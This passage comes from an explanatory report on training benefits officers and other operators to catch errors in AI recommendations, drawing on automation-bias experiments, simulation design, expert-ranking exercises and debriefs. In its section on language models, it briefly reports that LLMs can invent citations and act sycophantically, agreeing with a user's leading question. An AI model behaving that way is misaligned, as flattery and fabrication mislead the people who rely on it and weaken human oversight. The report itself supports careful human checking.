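This is some of the better evidence that telling people where to look works, because both groups had AI training and only one got the cues. The trial combined the overall figure with the case-by-case ratings, so it can't separate their effects, though the earlier arithmetic suggests that the ratings accounted for most of the benefit. The result may also overstate how well the method works, because the other LLMs were rating advice into which people had inserted errors, and they would probably be worse at catching errors they tend to make themselves. An officer who learned to follow the traffic light would then be complying with a second AI system rather than using judgement.

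### What language models make harder

Older systems sometimes made visibly odd errors, such as giving a negative age. An LLM usually writes its errors as fluently as everything else. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake this fluency for reliability, especially when a model adds citations or sounds assertive, and that current models can't reliably express how uncertain they are. They cite the lawyers who filed a court brief with six cases that an LLM had invented. Fluency probably makes automation bias worse, but Sánchez found no study that tested this directly.

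LLM output can also be mostly right. For example, the benefits system might now write in a file summary, "The claimant attended regularly until March, then missed three appointments and gave no reason." The officer checks the attendance log, confirms the first two claims and feels reassured. But the third claim, which the decision depends on, is false, because the reason is in a letter. The freelancers seem to have been misled in the same way. Training should therefore have officers identify the claim that the decision depends on and check it first, against the original document.

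Uneven performance makes it harder to define groups of risky cases. People expect someone who can do a hard task to manage an easy one, but Anthis and colleagues note that LLMs can fail to count the letters in a common word even though they can summarise vast amounts of text. They think users need to see clearly where a tool is good and bad, but that its strengths needn't resemble a person's. For example, a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, yet people can easily tell when to use one.

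LLMs have no such obvious boundary. One that accurately summarises a tenancy agreement might miscount the days between two dates in it. Because the same chat window accepts any request, officers will also use it for tasks that nobody at the agency has tested. The lesson should list the tasks with measured error rates and tell officers to treat the error rate for any other task as unknown.

The wording of a question also matters. Ibrahim and colleagues describe LLMs as sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with what the user already believes. An officer who types "this looks like fraud, doesn't it?" may get agreement that a neutral question would not have produced. So she has to learn how her prompts affect the reliability of the answers, which an operator reading a fixed recommendation never has to consider.

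### When the system changes

What an operator learns about a particular system can go out of date when the system is updated. Suppose the benefits agency installs a new version that can read typed letters. Errors on the 100 files with letters fall from 41 to 10. But the new version mishandles wage records for people with two employers, and errors on the 60 such files among the other 900 rise from 1 to 15. The remaining 840 files still contain 8 errors.

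| Files | Number | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a recent letter | 100 | 41 | 10 |
| Two employers | 60 | 1 | 15 |
| All others | 840 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 33 |

Overall accuracy has risen from 95% to 96.7%. But an officer who still follows the old lesson, correcting every error on the files with letters and accepting everything else, now lets 23 errors through, up from 9 with the old version. The agency's decisions have got worse even though the system has improved, because nobody updated the training.

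The following procedure would catch this. It is an inference from the arithmetic and experiments above, and no one has tested it as a whole.

1. Get notice of changes. The agency's contract should require the provider to announce new versions and to keep the old one available for a while. Changes to the prompt, the input data or the threshold for a recommendation count too. A fixed set of files, run through the system every week, can reveal changes that nobody announced.
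2. Run both versions on the same closed files before the switch, with extra files from the rare groups. A random sample of 100 files would contain only about ten with letters, and an accuracy estimate of 59% from ten files could be off by 30 percentage points in either direction. With 100 such files, the margin is about 10 points.
3. Read every file that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The overall score hides these files, and they are where new weaknesses show up. Look for a reason and a visible sign, then check the suspected pattern on fresh files.
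4. Rewrite the lesson, and take out the warnings that no longer apply. An officer who keeps reading every letter for errors that the new version rarely makes has less time for the files with two employers.
5. Teach the differences before the new version goes live. Show officers the same file under both versions, and have them predict the new version's performance on each group. Until they can, keep the old version or have people decide the affected files by hand.
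6. For the first few weeks, have someone recheck a sample of accepted recommendations from every group, including the supposedly safe ones. Closed files come from the past, and the new version may fail on a kind of claim that has only just started to arrive.

A small correction may need only a one-page notice and a few practice files. If the provider changes the model every two weeks and each comparison takes the agency a month, officers' training will always be out of date. The agency should then take updates less often, or use the system only for the kinds of file on which its accuracy has stayed the same across versions.

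## Practising on AI failures in simulation

A simulation lets an officer experience the system failures that a lesson can only describe, without harming any claimant. Whether that helps is disputed. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If that is literally true, the benefits agency should spend its training budget on something else.

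### What the discouraging studies tested

The conclusion about training rests largely on experiments that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues ran in the late 1990s. In one, described in Skitka's NASA report, 144 students did her tracking and gauge-watching task, alone or in pairs, all with the automated aid. Over four simulated flights, the aid gave no instruction for six events that needed one, and gave wrong instructions six times. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they could have caught every wrong instruction by checking the right part of the screen.

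The researchers gave the students one of three briefings:

| What the trainer said | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check what the aid tells you | 3.84 |
| You must check what the aid tells you | 3.31 |
| People rely too much on such aids and make two kinds of error, which the trainer explained; you must check | 2.59 |

All the students then had a demonstration and five minutes of practice. Those who heard about the two kinds of error followed significantly fewer wrong instructions than either of the other groups. But the briefings made no detectable difference to omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" next to each instruction reduced either kind of error. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the study, reports the same pattern. In a parallel simulator study, professional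 pilots in two-person crews also showed the bias, despite explicit training to verify the automation's output.

A few minutes of explanation cut commission errors by about a third, though students who had just heard about the bias still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The review's conclusion is fair if "prevented" means eliminated, but training did have some effect. These studies are also a poor guide to what practice can do, because the training was mostly explanation. A briefing may help more when the aid gives a wrong instruction than when it stays silent, because an instruction can remind the operator of the briefing, whereas silence gives her no reminder to look.

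### The Berlin experiments

Manzey's own laboratory, at the Berlin Institute of Technology, tried letting people experience the failures. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which normally kept cabin conditions such as oxygen and pressure within limits automatically. When a valve blocked or a sensor broke, an alarm came on, and an automated aid identified the fault and proposed a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis against the raw readings, but they had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph to see its reading for ten seconds. The computer could therefore log everything they looked at. The researchers worked out which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, and scored participants on the share they had opened. Two side tasks, recording a reading every minute and responding to an icon that appeared at random, kept participants busy.

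In an early experiment with 24 participants, half encountered wrong diagnoses from a diagnostic aid during training, while the others were only told that the aid might fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey) reports that the first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the system more when the aid reported no fault. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis in the test. That is about five people, too few to tell whether encountering wrong diagnoses in training had improved participants' decisions as well as their checking.

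Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite case, in which the aid misses a fault. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand, and came back on another day to learn to use the aid. The researchers told them all that it could fail and to cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and caught all ten for the other half. The students whose aid missed faults had to write down every fault they found, and the experimenter gave them feedback on their records after each 20-minute unit to make sure they noticed both misses.

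The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Error in the test | Warning only | Warning and practice on missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

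Practice made a large difference to how students handled the first missed fault. The difference had disappeared by the second, probably because the students who had only heard a warning had now experienced a failure too. The students with practice had also looked at more readings while no alarm was on, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

None of this protected them from the wrong diagnosis. By the time it appeared, the aid had missed at least two faults for every student that day, yet about three-quarters of the students accepted the diagnosis. They seem to have learned that the aid could miss a fault, but not to have become more doubtful about the faults it did report. Bahner and colleagues see a benefit in this, because people who can tell an aid's weak functions from its strong ones don't have to distrust all of it. They conclude that training should include failures of every function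 the aid performs.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested whether experiencing one wrong diagnosis from an automated aid protects people from following a later one. The 88 participants were engineering students who had first passed a test of finding faults by hand, and all were warned to cross-check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All the students then received five or twenty correct diagnoses, depending on their group, followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students for whom this was the first failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had already experienced one.

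A single failure also had a lasting effect on checking. Among students who saw the long run of 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the aid fail early opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for those who hadn't. Students' stated trust in the aid fell after the early failure and slowly recovered as it kept diagnosing correctly, but their checking did not decline. The extra checking didn't make them detectably slower to decide.

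The researchers also asked why the 11 students had followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped part of the check. The other five had opened every reading they needed, and the readings contradicted the diagnosis. When the simulation stopped, four of those five could not correctly report what they had just looked at. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

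Manzey and colleagues report a separate experiment with 56 students that produced more errors of this kind. Of 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the necessary readings. The students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it had not. The benefits agency planned to score whether an officer opens the claimant's post before deciding, but an officer can open every letter without taking any of them in, so the trainer also needs to ask what the letters contained.

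### How much weight these results can bear

The experiments suggest that practice protects people mainly against the kind of failure they practised on. Exposure to wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses, and exposure to missed faults made them watch the system between alarms. The pattern is more credible because it appeared for both kinds of failure.

The numbers are small, though. In the experiment on missed faults, 18% means two people out of eleven. In the larger experiment, the groups differed by seven students. A comparison among 23 people also might not have detected a moderate benefit, so practice on missed faults may have reduced commission errors somewhat. Still, the error rate of 74% shows that it left most people unprotected.

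Error rates also varied greatly between experiments. About a fifth of participants followed the wrong diagnosis in one study and about three-quarters in another, though both used the same kind of aid in the same laboratory. These percentages are therefore not a reliable way to predict how many errors a course would prevent at work.

The students also took the test on the same day as their practice or first failure, so the results don't show whether the protection lasts for a month. And checking was easier for them than it is for many operators. Two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses, whereas the benefits officer may have to interpret an ambiguous letter and then reach someone by telephone.

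Medicine could provide more relevant evidence, but medical researchers have mostly planted AI errors to test doctors rather than teach them, as in the ChatGPT trial in Pakistan. To test training in such a trial, researchers would have to give two groups the same general AI course, show only one group which recommendations were wrong and why, and then give both groups new cases some weeks later. Few experiments of this kind seem to have been published, even in 2025 and 2026. For now, the most direct evidence on how to practise comes from engineering students supervising a simulated spacecraft.

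### Building the scenarios

The benefits agency already has a list of its system's weaknesses, which it made by comparing the system's recommendations with closed files. The scenario writers can sort these weaknesses into classes of failure. They need to write several scenarios for each class, because a trainee who has only seen an example with a hospital letter may learn to look for hospital letters instead of learning that the system can't read the post.

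| Class of failure | Versions to practise | Similar case in which the system is right |
|---|---|---|
| The system recommends stopping a payment that is due | A letter explains the missed appointments; a late wage record hides a lost job | There is a recent letter, but it only gives a new telephone number |
| The system raises no alert about a danger | A letter mentions suicide; a neighbour writes that the claimant has stopped eating | A worrying letter is on file, and a specialist has already dealt with it |
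| One fault affects many files | Twenty files give the same odd reason; all the appointments at one office appear as missed | Twenty files give the same reason because a large employer has raised everyone's pay |

The right-hand column keeps trainees from simply rejecting every file with a letter. Writers should also hold some versions in reserve for later courses.

Some classes of failure deserve more practice than others. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared two ways automation can fail for the first time after working properly for a long time. Wrong advice reduced people's accuracy much more than missing advice did, which is a reason to spend more time on wrong recommendations where the two failures would do similar harm. But the agency should still train people on missing alerts, because one could lead to a death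 and the briefings in Skitka's experiment did not reduce omission errors.

Trainees know that the system will fail at some point, so the trainer can only conceal when and how. Reichenbach and colleagues told every student that the session would have five half-hour blocks, but stopped it after one block for some and after four for the rest, so that nobody could guess that the next fault would be the last. A trainer at the agency can vary where the failures fall, give trainees different sequences, and run some sessions in which nothing goes wrong. These are simple ways to produce the "unbriefed surprises" that the Defense Science Board wanted for Patriot crews.

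Airlines have thought about this problem for longer, because pilots used to repeat much the same manoeuvres at every periodic check. A pilot who knows that an engine will fail just after take-off can practise the correct response, but not how to recognise an unexpected failure. Annemarie Landman and her colleagues in the Netherlands trained two groups of airline pilots in a simulator, one with predictable exercises and the other with varied, unpredictable ones. When the pilots later faced an unexpected problem, the second group handled it better. The groups were small, and the later problem was also simulated. Still, the experiment compares two ways of practising, whereas the Berlin experiments compared people who had encountered a failure with people who had not.

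Aviation regulators have taken a similar approach with *evidence-based training*, for which the International Civil Aviation Organization published a manual in 2013. Airlines use data from accidents, ordinary flights and earlier training to choose what pilots practise. Instructors assess general competencies, such as problem-solving and managing workload, as well as specific manoeuvres. The name refers to this use of data, which does not by itself show that pilots trained this way cope better with surprises. The agency can do the same by turning successful appeals, complaints and errors found in rechecks into new scenarios.

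Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention. A trainee who reviews one file in a quiet room has little reason to skip a check, so she isn't practising under the conditions in which she is likely to skip one. The exercise should have a full queue, a ringing telephone and the ordinary daily target. The Berlin students had two side tasks because real supervision rarely gets anyone's whole attention.

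It makes sense to add time pressure gradually. If a trainee can find the decisive letter when she has plenty of time but misses it with thirty files waiting, the trainer knows she has the skill but needs help managing her attention. If she first sees such a file under pressure and misses the letter, he can't tell whether the problem is her skill or her attention.

The trainer should let a wrong decision stand. If the trainee wrongly stops a payment to a man in hospital, the exercise can continue to the following week, when his sister rings to ask why his rent payment has bounced. The trainee can then work out in a debrief where her check went wrong.

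After an omission error, the trainer has to make sure the trainee finds out about the failure. Someone who overlooks a letter about suicide sees an ordinary file and moves on to the next one. If nobody tells her about the letter, the exercise has rewarded her for skipping the check. The Berlin experimenters avoided this by having students write down the faults they noticed and giving them feedback on the list.

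Before revealing the error, the trainer should ask what the trainee looked at and what it showed, as Reichenbach and colleagues did. If she opened the letter without taking it in, or understood it but decided that the system was more likely to be right, more practice at searching files won't help her.

### How often the system should fail

If the system fails too rarely in training, trainees learn to trust it. If 5% of its real recommendations are wrong, a practice set of 40 typical files would contain about two errors. A type of error that affects 1% of files would be missing from about two-thirds of such sets (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67), so most trainees would start work without having seen it.

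If the system fails too often, trainees may learn to reject its output indiscriminately. An officer who practised on files where half the recommendations were wrong might learn only to reject half of them. If 50 of 1,000 real recommendations were wrong, rejecting a random half would correct about 25 errors and create about 475, and the agency's accuracy would fall from 95% to about 50%.

Researchers have not established the best failure rate between these extremes. In Berlin, two missed faults out of ten were enough to change how students monitored the system. One wrong diagnosis followed by 20 correct ones, a failure rate of less than 5%, kept their checking high. An early failure that the trainee notices may therefore matter more than a large number of failures. But neither Bahner and colleagues nor Reichenbach and colleagues reported how often the students rejected correct diagnoses, so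 it is unclear whether the extra vigilance made them do so more often.

Making trainees more pessimistic about the system is not enough. In Skitka's experiment comparing students with and without an aid, the aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it thought it had announced only about 81%. They still followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44 among 39 students). Doubt may have led them to check, or checking may have led them to notice more errors and so to doubt the aid.

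The agency can avoid much of the dilemma by changing the mix of files and leaving the error rates within each group alone. With the old version's error rates, 41% on files with a recent letter and 1% on the others, a practice set with 50 files of each kind would contain about 21 errors:

- Files with a letter: 50 × 0.41 = 20.5 errors
- Other files: 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 errors

Trainees would see about 20 errors, compared with the five they would meet in 100 ordinary files, and would still learn when to doubt the system. Most files with letters would still have a correct recommendation, so trainees who rejected them all would score poorly.

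Some failures are so rare that even this method would produce hardly any examples. The trainer has to add examples of these failures and should tell the trainees afterwards how rare they are. The stream of files also needs to return to its normal mix before the course ends, because an officer at work will go through long stretches in which every recommendation is right. A final exercise might include one error near the start, then a hundred or more correct recommendations, then an error of a different class.

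No one appears to have tested this sequence, but the agency can check whether it has gone too far by counting the correct recommendations each trainee rejects. If a trainee's count rises during the error-heavy practice and stays high once the mix returns to normal, she has become more suspicious of the system without getting better at recognising its errors. She then needs more pairs of similar files, one with a wrong recommendation and one with a right one, rather than more failures.

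## Exercises for decisions that no rule settles

Practice with planted errors works when somebody knows the right answer. The benefits officer also has to decide cases on which competent colleagues disagree, such as whether two people at one address live as a couple. In these cases a trainer has to examine how she reasoned, because there is no planted mistake for her to catch. Architects, lawyers and doctors have long trained for decisions like this.

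### What professional education adds

Skills training usually starts with a problem that is already defined. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), the philosopher Donald Schön argued that professionals spend much of their effort working out what the problem is. They try something, see what happens and revise their view as they go, which he called *reflection-in-action*. In one of his examples, an architecture student can't make her design for a school fit a sloping site. Her teacher draws over her sketch and explains what each change would do to the building and the slope. The student learns partly from his comments and partly from seeing which ideas fail on paper.

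An AI recommendation already defines the problem. If the system recommends stopping a woman's payment because a second adult has moved in, the officer will naturally ask whether the two are a couple. She may not think to ask whether the woman has taken in a sick relative and now needs more help. To practise reflection, the officer could restate the problem in her own words before deciding, and have an experienced colleague question her version.

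In the case method, which law and business schools use, students read about a real dispute or business decision and come to class ready to defend a position. The teacher questions them and changes the facts to see whether the position still holds. Classmates who read the same case and reached a different conclusion do much of the correcting. The method has a drawback for training operators, because the case writer has already picked out the relevant facts. An officer who makes mistakes because they leave letters unopened needs to practise on the complete, unedited file.

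Junior doctors learn on real patients under supervision. The junior examines the patient, settles on a diagnosis and a plan, and presents both to a senior doctor, who asks for the evidence and may examine the patient again. In one common teaching routine, the senior waits to give an opinion until the junior has said what she thinks and why. Supervisors allow more independence as juniors show they can handle it. The junior gets correction from someone who has seen the same patient, but this takes a lot of the senior's time, and the junior may learn what her supervisor likes to hear.

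In each of these traditions, learners take a position and give reasons before an expert responds. The traditions are much older than AI review, so their success in the professions doesn't show that they protect against automation bias.

### Two models of procedures

An officer who reasons about cases will eventually meet one that the agency's procedure doesn't fit. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2003) describes two models of procedures, which organisations usually hold without stating them.

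| | Safety comes from following procedures | Safety comes from knowing when they fit |
|---|---|---|
| What a procedure is | The best-thought-out, and so the safest, way to do the job | A resource that cannot cover every circumstance |
| What it takes to apply one | Mostly simple if-then thinking | Skilled judgement about the situation |
| What the organisation should do | Teach the procedures and make sure people follow them | Find out why practice differs from the procedures, and develop people's skill at adapting them |

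Dekker favours the model on the right. He points out that investigators often find that people broke procedures before an accident, but that people also break them when nothing goes wrong. Aircraft mechanics, for example, may have half an hour to prepare a plane with several faults and may lack the right tools. They improvise, and their supervisors assume from the signature that they followed the manual.

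His main example is an airliner that crashed near Halifax, Canada, in 1998, killing all 229 people aboard. After the pilots noticed smoke, the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early. The captain wanted to work through the checklists first, and the fire made the aircraft uncontrollable before they could land.

Dekker calls the pilots' position a double bind. People may cause harm by sticking to a procedure that doesn't fit or by departing from it without knowing enough, and others will blame them for rigidity in the first case and for breaking the rules in the second. Pressure to comply makes the first failure more likely, and freedom without skill the second.

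The crash illustrates the dilemma well but is weak evidence for either model. Dekker relied on a newspaper account. Canada's official investigators, who reported after he wrote, calculated that the fire left too little time to land safely at Halifax even if the crew had begun descending immediately.

A rule for treating sepsis makes a better test because it covers many patients. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. A US federal quality measure called SEP-1 requires hospitals to complete a series of steps within time limits, and a case fails if any step is missed. The steps include blood cultures, antibiotics and, for certain patients, 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or 2.4 litres for someone who weighs 80 kilograms.

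Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, review the evidence on complying with SEP-1, a measure of sepsis care. In a large matched study of Medicare patients, those whose care complied were less likely to die within 30 days, which supports following the measure. But complicated cases may be both harder to treat by the rule and more likely to end in death, so compliance may not explain the whole difference. The measure's fixed dose of fluid can also harm a patient with a weak heart or lungs.

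Each model seems correct for part of the rule. A doctor rarely needs discretion over whether to take a blood culture before giving antibiotics, but she does need it when deciding how much fluid to give a patient with heart failure. The benefits agency divided its decisions between rules and judgement in the same way.

Guidance from the Norwegian industry federation Norsk Industri, *Does accepting that there is a gap between “work-as-imagined” vs “work-as-done”*, takes the middle position that workers should follow the rules and speak up if they can't. That suits an officer who has time to ask, but not a remote driver with a shuttle stopped in traffic. Dekker wants people who must adapt on the spot to be trained in when and how to do it, though he admits that how to teach this is an open question. One idea he cites is for an airline to decide in advance which tasks overloaded pilots should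 drop first, and to train them to drop those.

### Tactical decision games

A *tactical decision game* gives trainees a short, ambiguous situation and a few minutes to decide what to do. The *Marine Corps Gazette*, a magazine for US Marines, has printed such games for readers to solve by post and published the best answers a month later. A trainer at the benefits agency could run one like this:

1. The trainer reads out the situation. It is 11.50, and payments close at noon. The system recommends stopping payment to a mother of three who has missed three appointments. One letter to her has come back, and she isn't answering her phone. A note from the front desk reads only "brother rang, will ring again".
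2. Trainees have three minutes to write down exactly what they will do, including whom they will call and what they will ask.
3. One trainee reads out her decision. The trainer asks what she assumed and what would change her mind, and the others challenge her.
4. The trainer adds a fact. At 11.56 the brother rings to say that she has gone abroad, but he won't say for how long. Everyone decides again.

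The time limit prevents trainees from waiting for certainty, and the new fact shows whether they can revise a decision they have just defended. In *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, Klein and Borders (2016) say that mediocre facilitators have produced disappointing results with these games, partly because the games come with no systematic way to evaluate an answer. They believe that a small group with a skilled facilitator learns more from the games than from their own ShadowBox method, but they have no data on this.

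### ShadowBox

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed the method now called *ShadowBox* so that trainees could learn how experts think without an expert having to coach each one. It works as follows:

1. Several experts work through a written scenario in advance. At each decision point they rank a few options and explain their ranking. The options may be actions, goals, cues to watch or information to seek.
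2. The designers combine the experts' answers and include a minority view if the experts disagree.
3. The trainee ranks the same options and writes down her reasons.
4. She then sees the experts' rankings and reasons, and writes down what they noticed that she had missed.

Klein and Borders describe three trials, one by Hintze and two of their own. Hintze scored how closely trainees' full rankings matched the experts'. Klein and Borders measured the share of decision points where a trainee's first choice matched the panel's.

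| Trainees | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 newly promoted fire officers | One day | On the last scenario, 86.9 with expert feedback and 73.6 without |
| About 60 Marines | About 3 hours | On the last scenario, 0.59 with expert feedback and 0.44 without |
| 30 Army lieutenants | 47 minutes on average | 0.48 on the first scenario and 0.58 on the last, with no comparison group |

Klein and Borders say the Marines who received feedback did 28% better than those who didn't, but their averages imply 34%. Since each scenario had three or four decision points, the difference is about one extra match in every two scenarios. Eight of the 29 Marines with feedback and ten of the 30 lieutenants finished further from the experts than they started.

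The scores measure agreement with experts, and nobody checked whether the trainees did their jobs better afterwards. This is a serious limitation because of how the experts were chosen. The two military trials taught soldiers to gain civilians' trust, and Klein and Borders dropped five of their eight experts because their answers didn't reflect that aim. Those five had little experience of working cooperatively with civilians, so there was a reason to exclude them. But a trainee could then raise his score by guessing how the remaining three would answer, and he would be deferring to the panel instead of a machine. Both researchers also have ties to ShadowBox LLC, a company named after the method.

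The agency can reduce this risk through the questions it asks. When Klein and Borders's team asked child-protection workers which action they would take, the workers tried to conform to the guidelines. Questions about which cues to watch distinguished highly skilled workers from ordinary ones much more clearly. So "What would you check next?" is probably a better question for a benefits officer than "Would you accept the recommendation?" The trainer should also assess the officer's reasons separately from her ranking, and let her keep a ranking she can defend. If a closed file contains the established facts, they should take precedence over the panel's judgement.

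### Deciding before seeing the AI's output

In commit-first practice, the trainee records her decision, her confidence in it and the fact that mattered most before she sees the system's decision. If she then changes her decision, she has to name the fact that changed her mind. An officer deciding a claim couldn't just write "the system was 93% sure", because that isn't a new fact about the claimant.

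Researchers call techniques that interrupt quick acceptance in this way *cognitive forcing functions*. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the example of a doctor, who might have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

The best-known experiment with AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. They recruited 200 people through a crowdworking site, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. Participants chose ingredients to replace in meals, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. One design made them decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. Together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions significantly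 more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but people tended to dislike the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*, benefited most.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing techniques failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of ways to improve appropriate reliance. Reliance improved in seven studies, got worse in five and showed no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about trained operators.

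The 2021 experiment also tested a way of presenting advice rather than a training course, so it didn't show whether people keep forming their own view once the screen shows them the recommendation first. To find out, the agency could give officers a few weeks of commit-first practice, then mix in files that show the recommendation immediately, and compare how many wrong recommendations each officer accepts in the two formats. It should also count the correct recommendations each officer rejects, because someone who has written down a bad first answer may defend it.

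### Debriefing the reasoning

Suppose two officers each stop a payment. One accepts the recommendation without opening the post, and the claimant turns out to have moved abroad. The other, handling a different claimant, reads everything, tries to phone him twice and speaks to his landlord, who says that he has left for good. The landlord is mistaken, and the claimant is in hospital. If trainers start the debrief with the results, they will praise the officer who checked nothing.

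As with planted errors, the trainer should hold back the outcome until the trainee has explained what she knew at the time, what she assumed, what else she considered, and what would have changed her mind. The trainer compares this account with the file and the log of what she opened before they discuss what happened and whether she could reasonably have found out. The first officer needs to hear that she was lucky, and the second might learn to ask a landlord how he knows.

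QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child-welfare agencies, lists the usual debrief questions: what people expected, what happened, what went well and why, and what they could improve. It reports that debriefs with individuals work better when an expert in the subject leads them and when they last longer than 20 minutes. It seems to matter little how closely the leader follows a set structure.

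The evidence that debriefs improve performance is fairly strong. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples, totalling 2,136 participants. To count as a debrief, a session had to involve the learners actively instead of just telling them what they had done wrong, aim at improvement rather than punishment, concern specific events, and draw on more than one source of information.

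On average, debriefs raised performance by 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 after the researchers removed three unusually large results. The larger figure, which they describe as a 25% improvement, corresponds to moving someone from the middle of the comparison group to about its 75th percentile, not to making 25% fewer mistakes. Debriefs with a facilitator had about three times the effect of those without one, but only two samples had no facilitator.

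Many of the studies did not assign people to groups at random, so something other than debriefing may explain part of the effect. The average also combines many kinds of performance, from simulator scores to supervisors' ratings. These results support debriefing as a way to learn from practice, but they don't show that it makes people better at resisting wrong AI advice.

### A complete exercise

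This exercise for the benefits officer combines these methods. It takes about an hour, and the trainer is someone who has decided claims by hand.

First, the trainee gets eight minutes with the file. Rosa, 61, has received the single person's rate for four years. The address register shows that Peter, 64, moved in seven months ago, and the wage records show that he has a steady job. The agency has given Rosa the required 14 days' notice. Her scanned post contains two relevant documents. In March, a week after Peter arrived, she wrote that he was her late sister's husband and was renting her back room for £60 a week until he found a flat. In August she named him as her partner on a hospital form.

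Before she sees the recommendation, the trainee writes down whether she thinks Rosa and Peter live as a couple, which fact matters most, and how confident she is on a scale from 1 to 5.

The trainer then reveals that the AI recommends stopping Rosa's payment on Friday because a second adult has lived at her address for more than six months. The system puts the probability that they are a couple at 93%. The trainer doesn't mention that the March letter, which the system can't read, conflicts with this.

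The trainee has five minutes to rank four options and give her reasons. Afterwards she sees how two experts ranked them:

| Option | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the recommendation and stop the payment on Friday | 4 | 3 |
| Reject it and close the query | 2 | 4 |
| Keep paying, phone Rosa today and decide within a week | 1 | 2 |
| Hold Friday's payment and interview both of them within two days | 3 | 1 |

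Expert A decided claims for 18 years. She gives most weight to the March letter because Rosa wrote it before anyone had questioned her and because £60 a week is a plausible rent for one room. She thinks people name on the form whoever will collect them from hospital, and may tick "partner" because there is no box for a brother-in-law. Holding the payment could leave Rosa without food money over the weekend.

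Expert B used to handle appeals. She points out that the letter describes a short stay and is seven months old. The hospital form is more recent, and Rosa had no financial reason to call Peter her partner. If they are a couple, every further payment adds to a debt that Rosa will have to repay. Expert B would hold one payment and settle the question quickly.

The trainee writes down what each expert noticed that she had missed, and anything that she noticed and they didn't. The debrief then covers these questions:

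- What did you think the problem was before you saw the recommendation?
- Did you change your mind afterwards, and if so, which fact changed it?
- What did the two documents in the post contain, and when did Rosa write each one?
- Why do the experts disagree? Do they read the evidence differently, or do they worry about different harms?
- What could Rosa tell you on the phone that would move you from one expert's choice to the other's?
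- Could Rosa follow your reasons and challenge them?
- What will you do differently on the next file?

Finally, the trainer changes one fact and asks for a new ranking. For example, Rosa and Peter now share a bank account, or the August form lists him as "lodger". A trainee who gives the same ranking for the same reasons probably wasn't using the evidence.

The trainer doesn't reveal whether Rosa and Peter are a couple, because the file is invented and has no answer. A trainee who puts the phone call first only because experts always seem to want one has matched Expert A's first choice without using judgement. Another trainee, who disagrees with both experts and closes the query, has done what the exercise asks if she can explain why the rent and the separate room outweigh the hospital form.

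## Practising objection, and giving operators the authority to object

In the exercise about Rosa, the trainer wants to hear the officer's disagreement. At work, the officer may have to raise it with a team leader who has a backlog, and may be the only person who has read the file. People in that position often notice a problem and go along with it anyway.

### Seeing an error and acting on it

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on nurses working the night shift. A researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses, none of whom had met him, and asked each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. Hospital rules didn't allow nurses to give medication on a telephone order, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. The caller said he was in a desperate hurry and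 would sign the form when he arrived. Twenty-one of the nurses went to give the drug, which was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped them.

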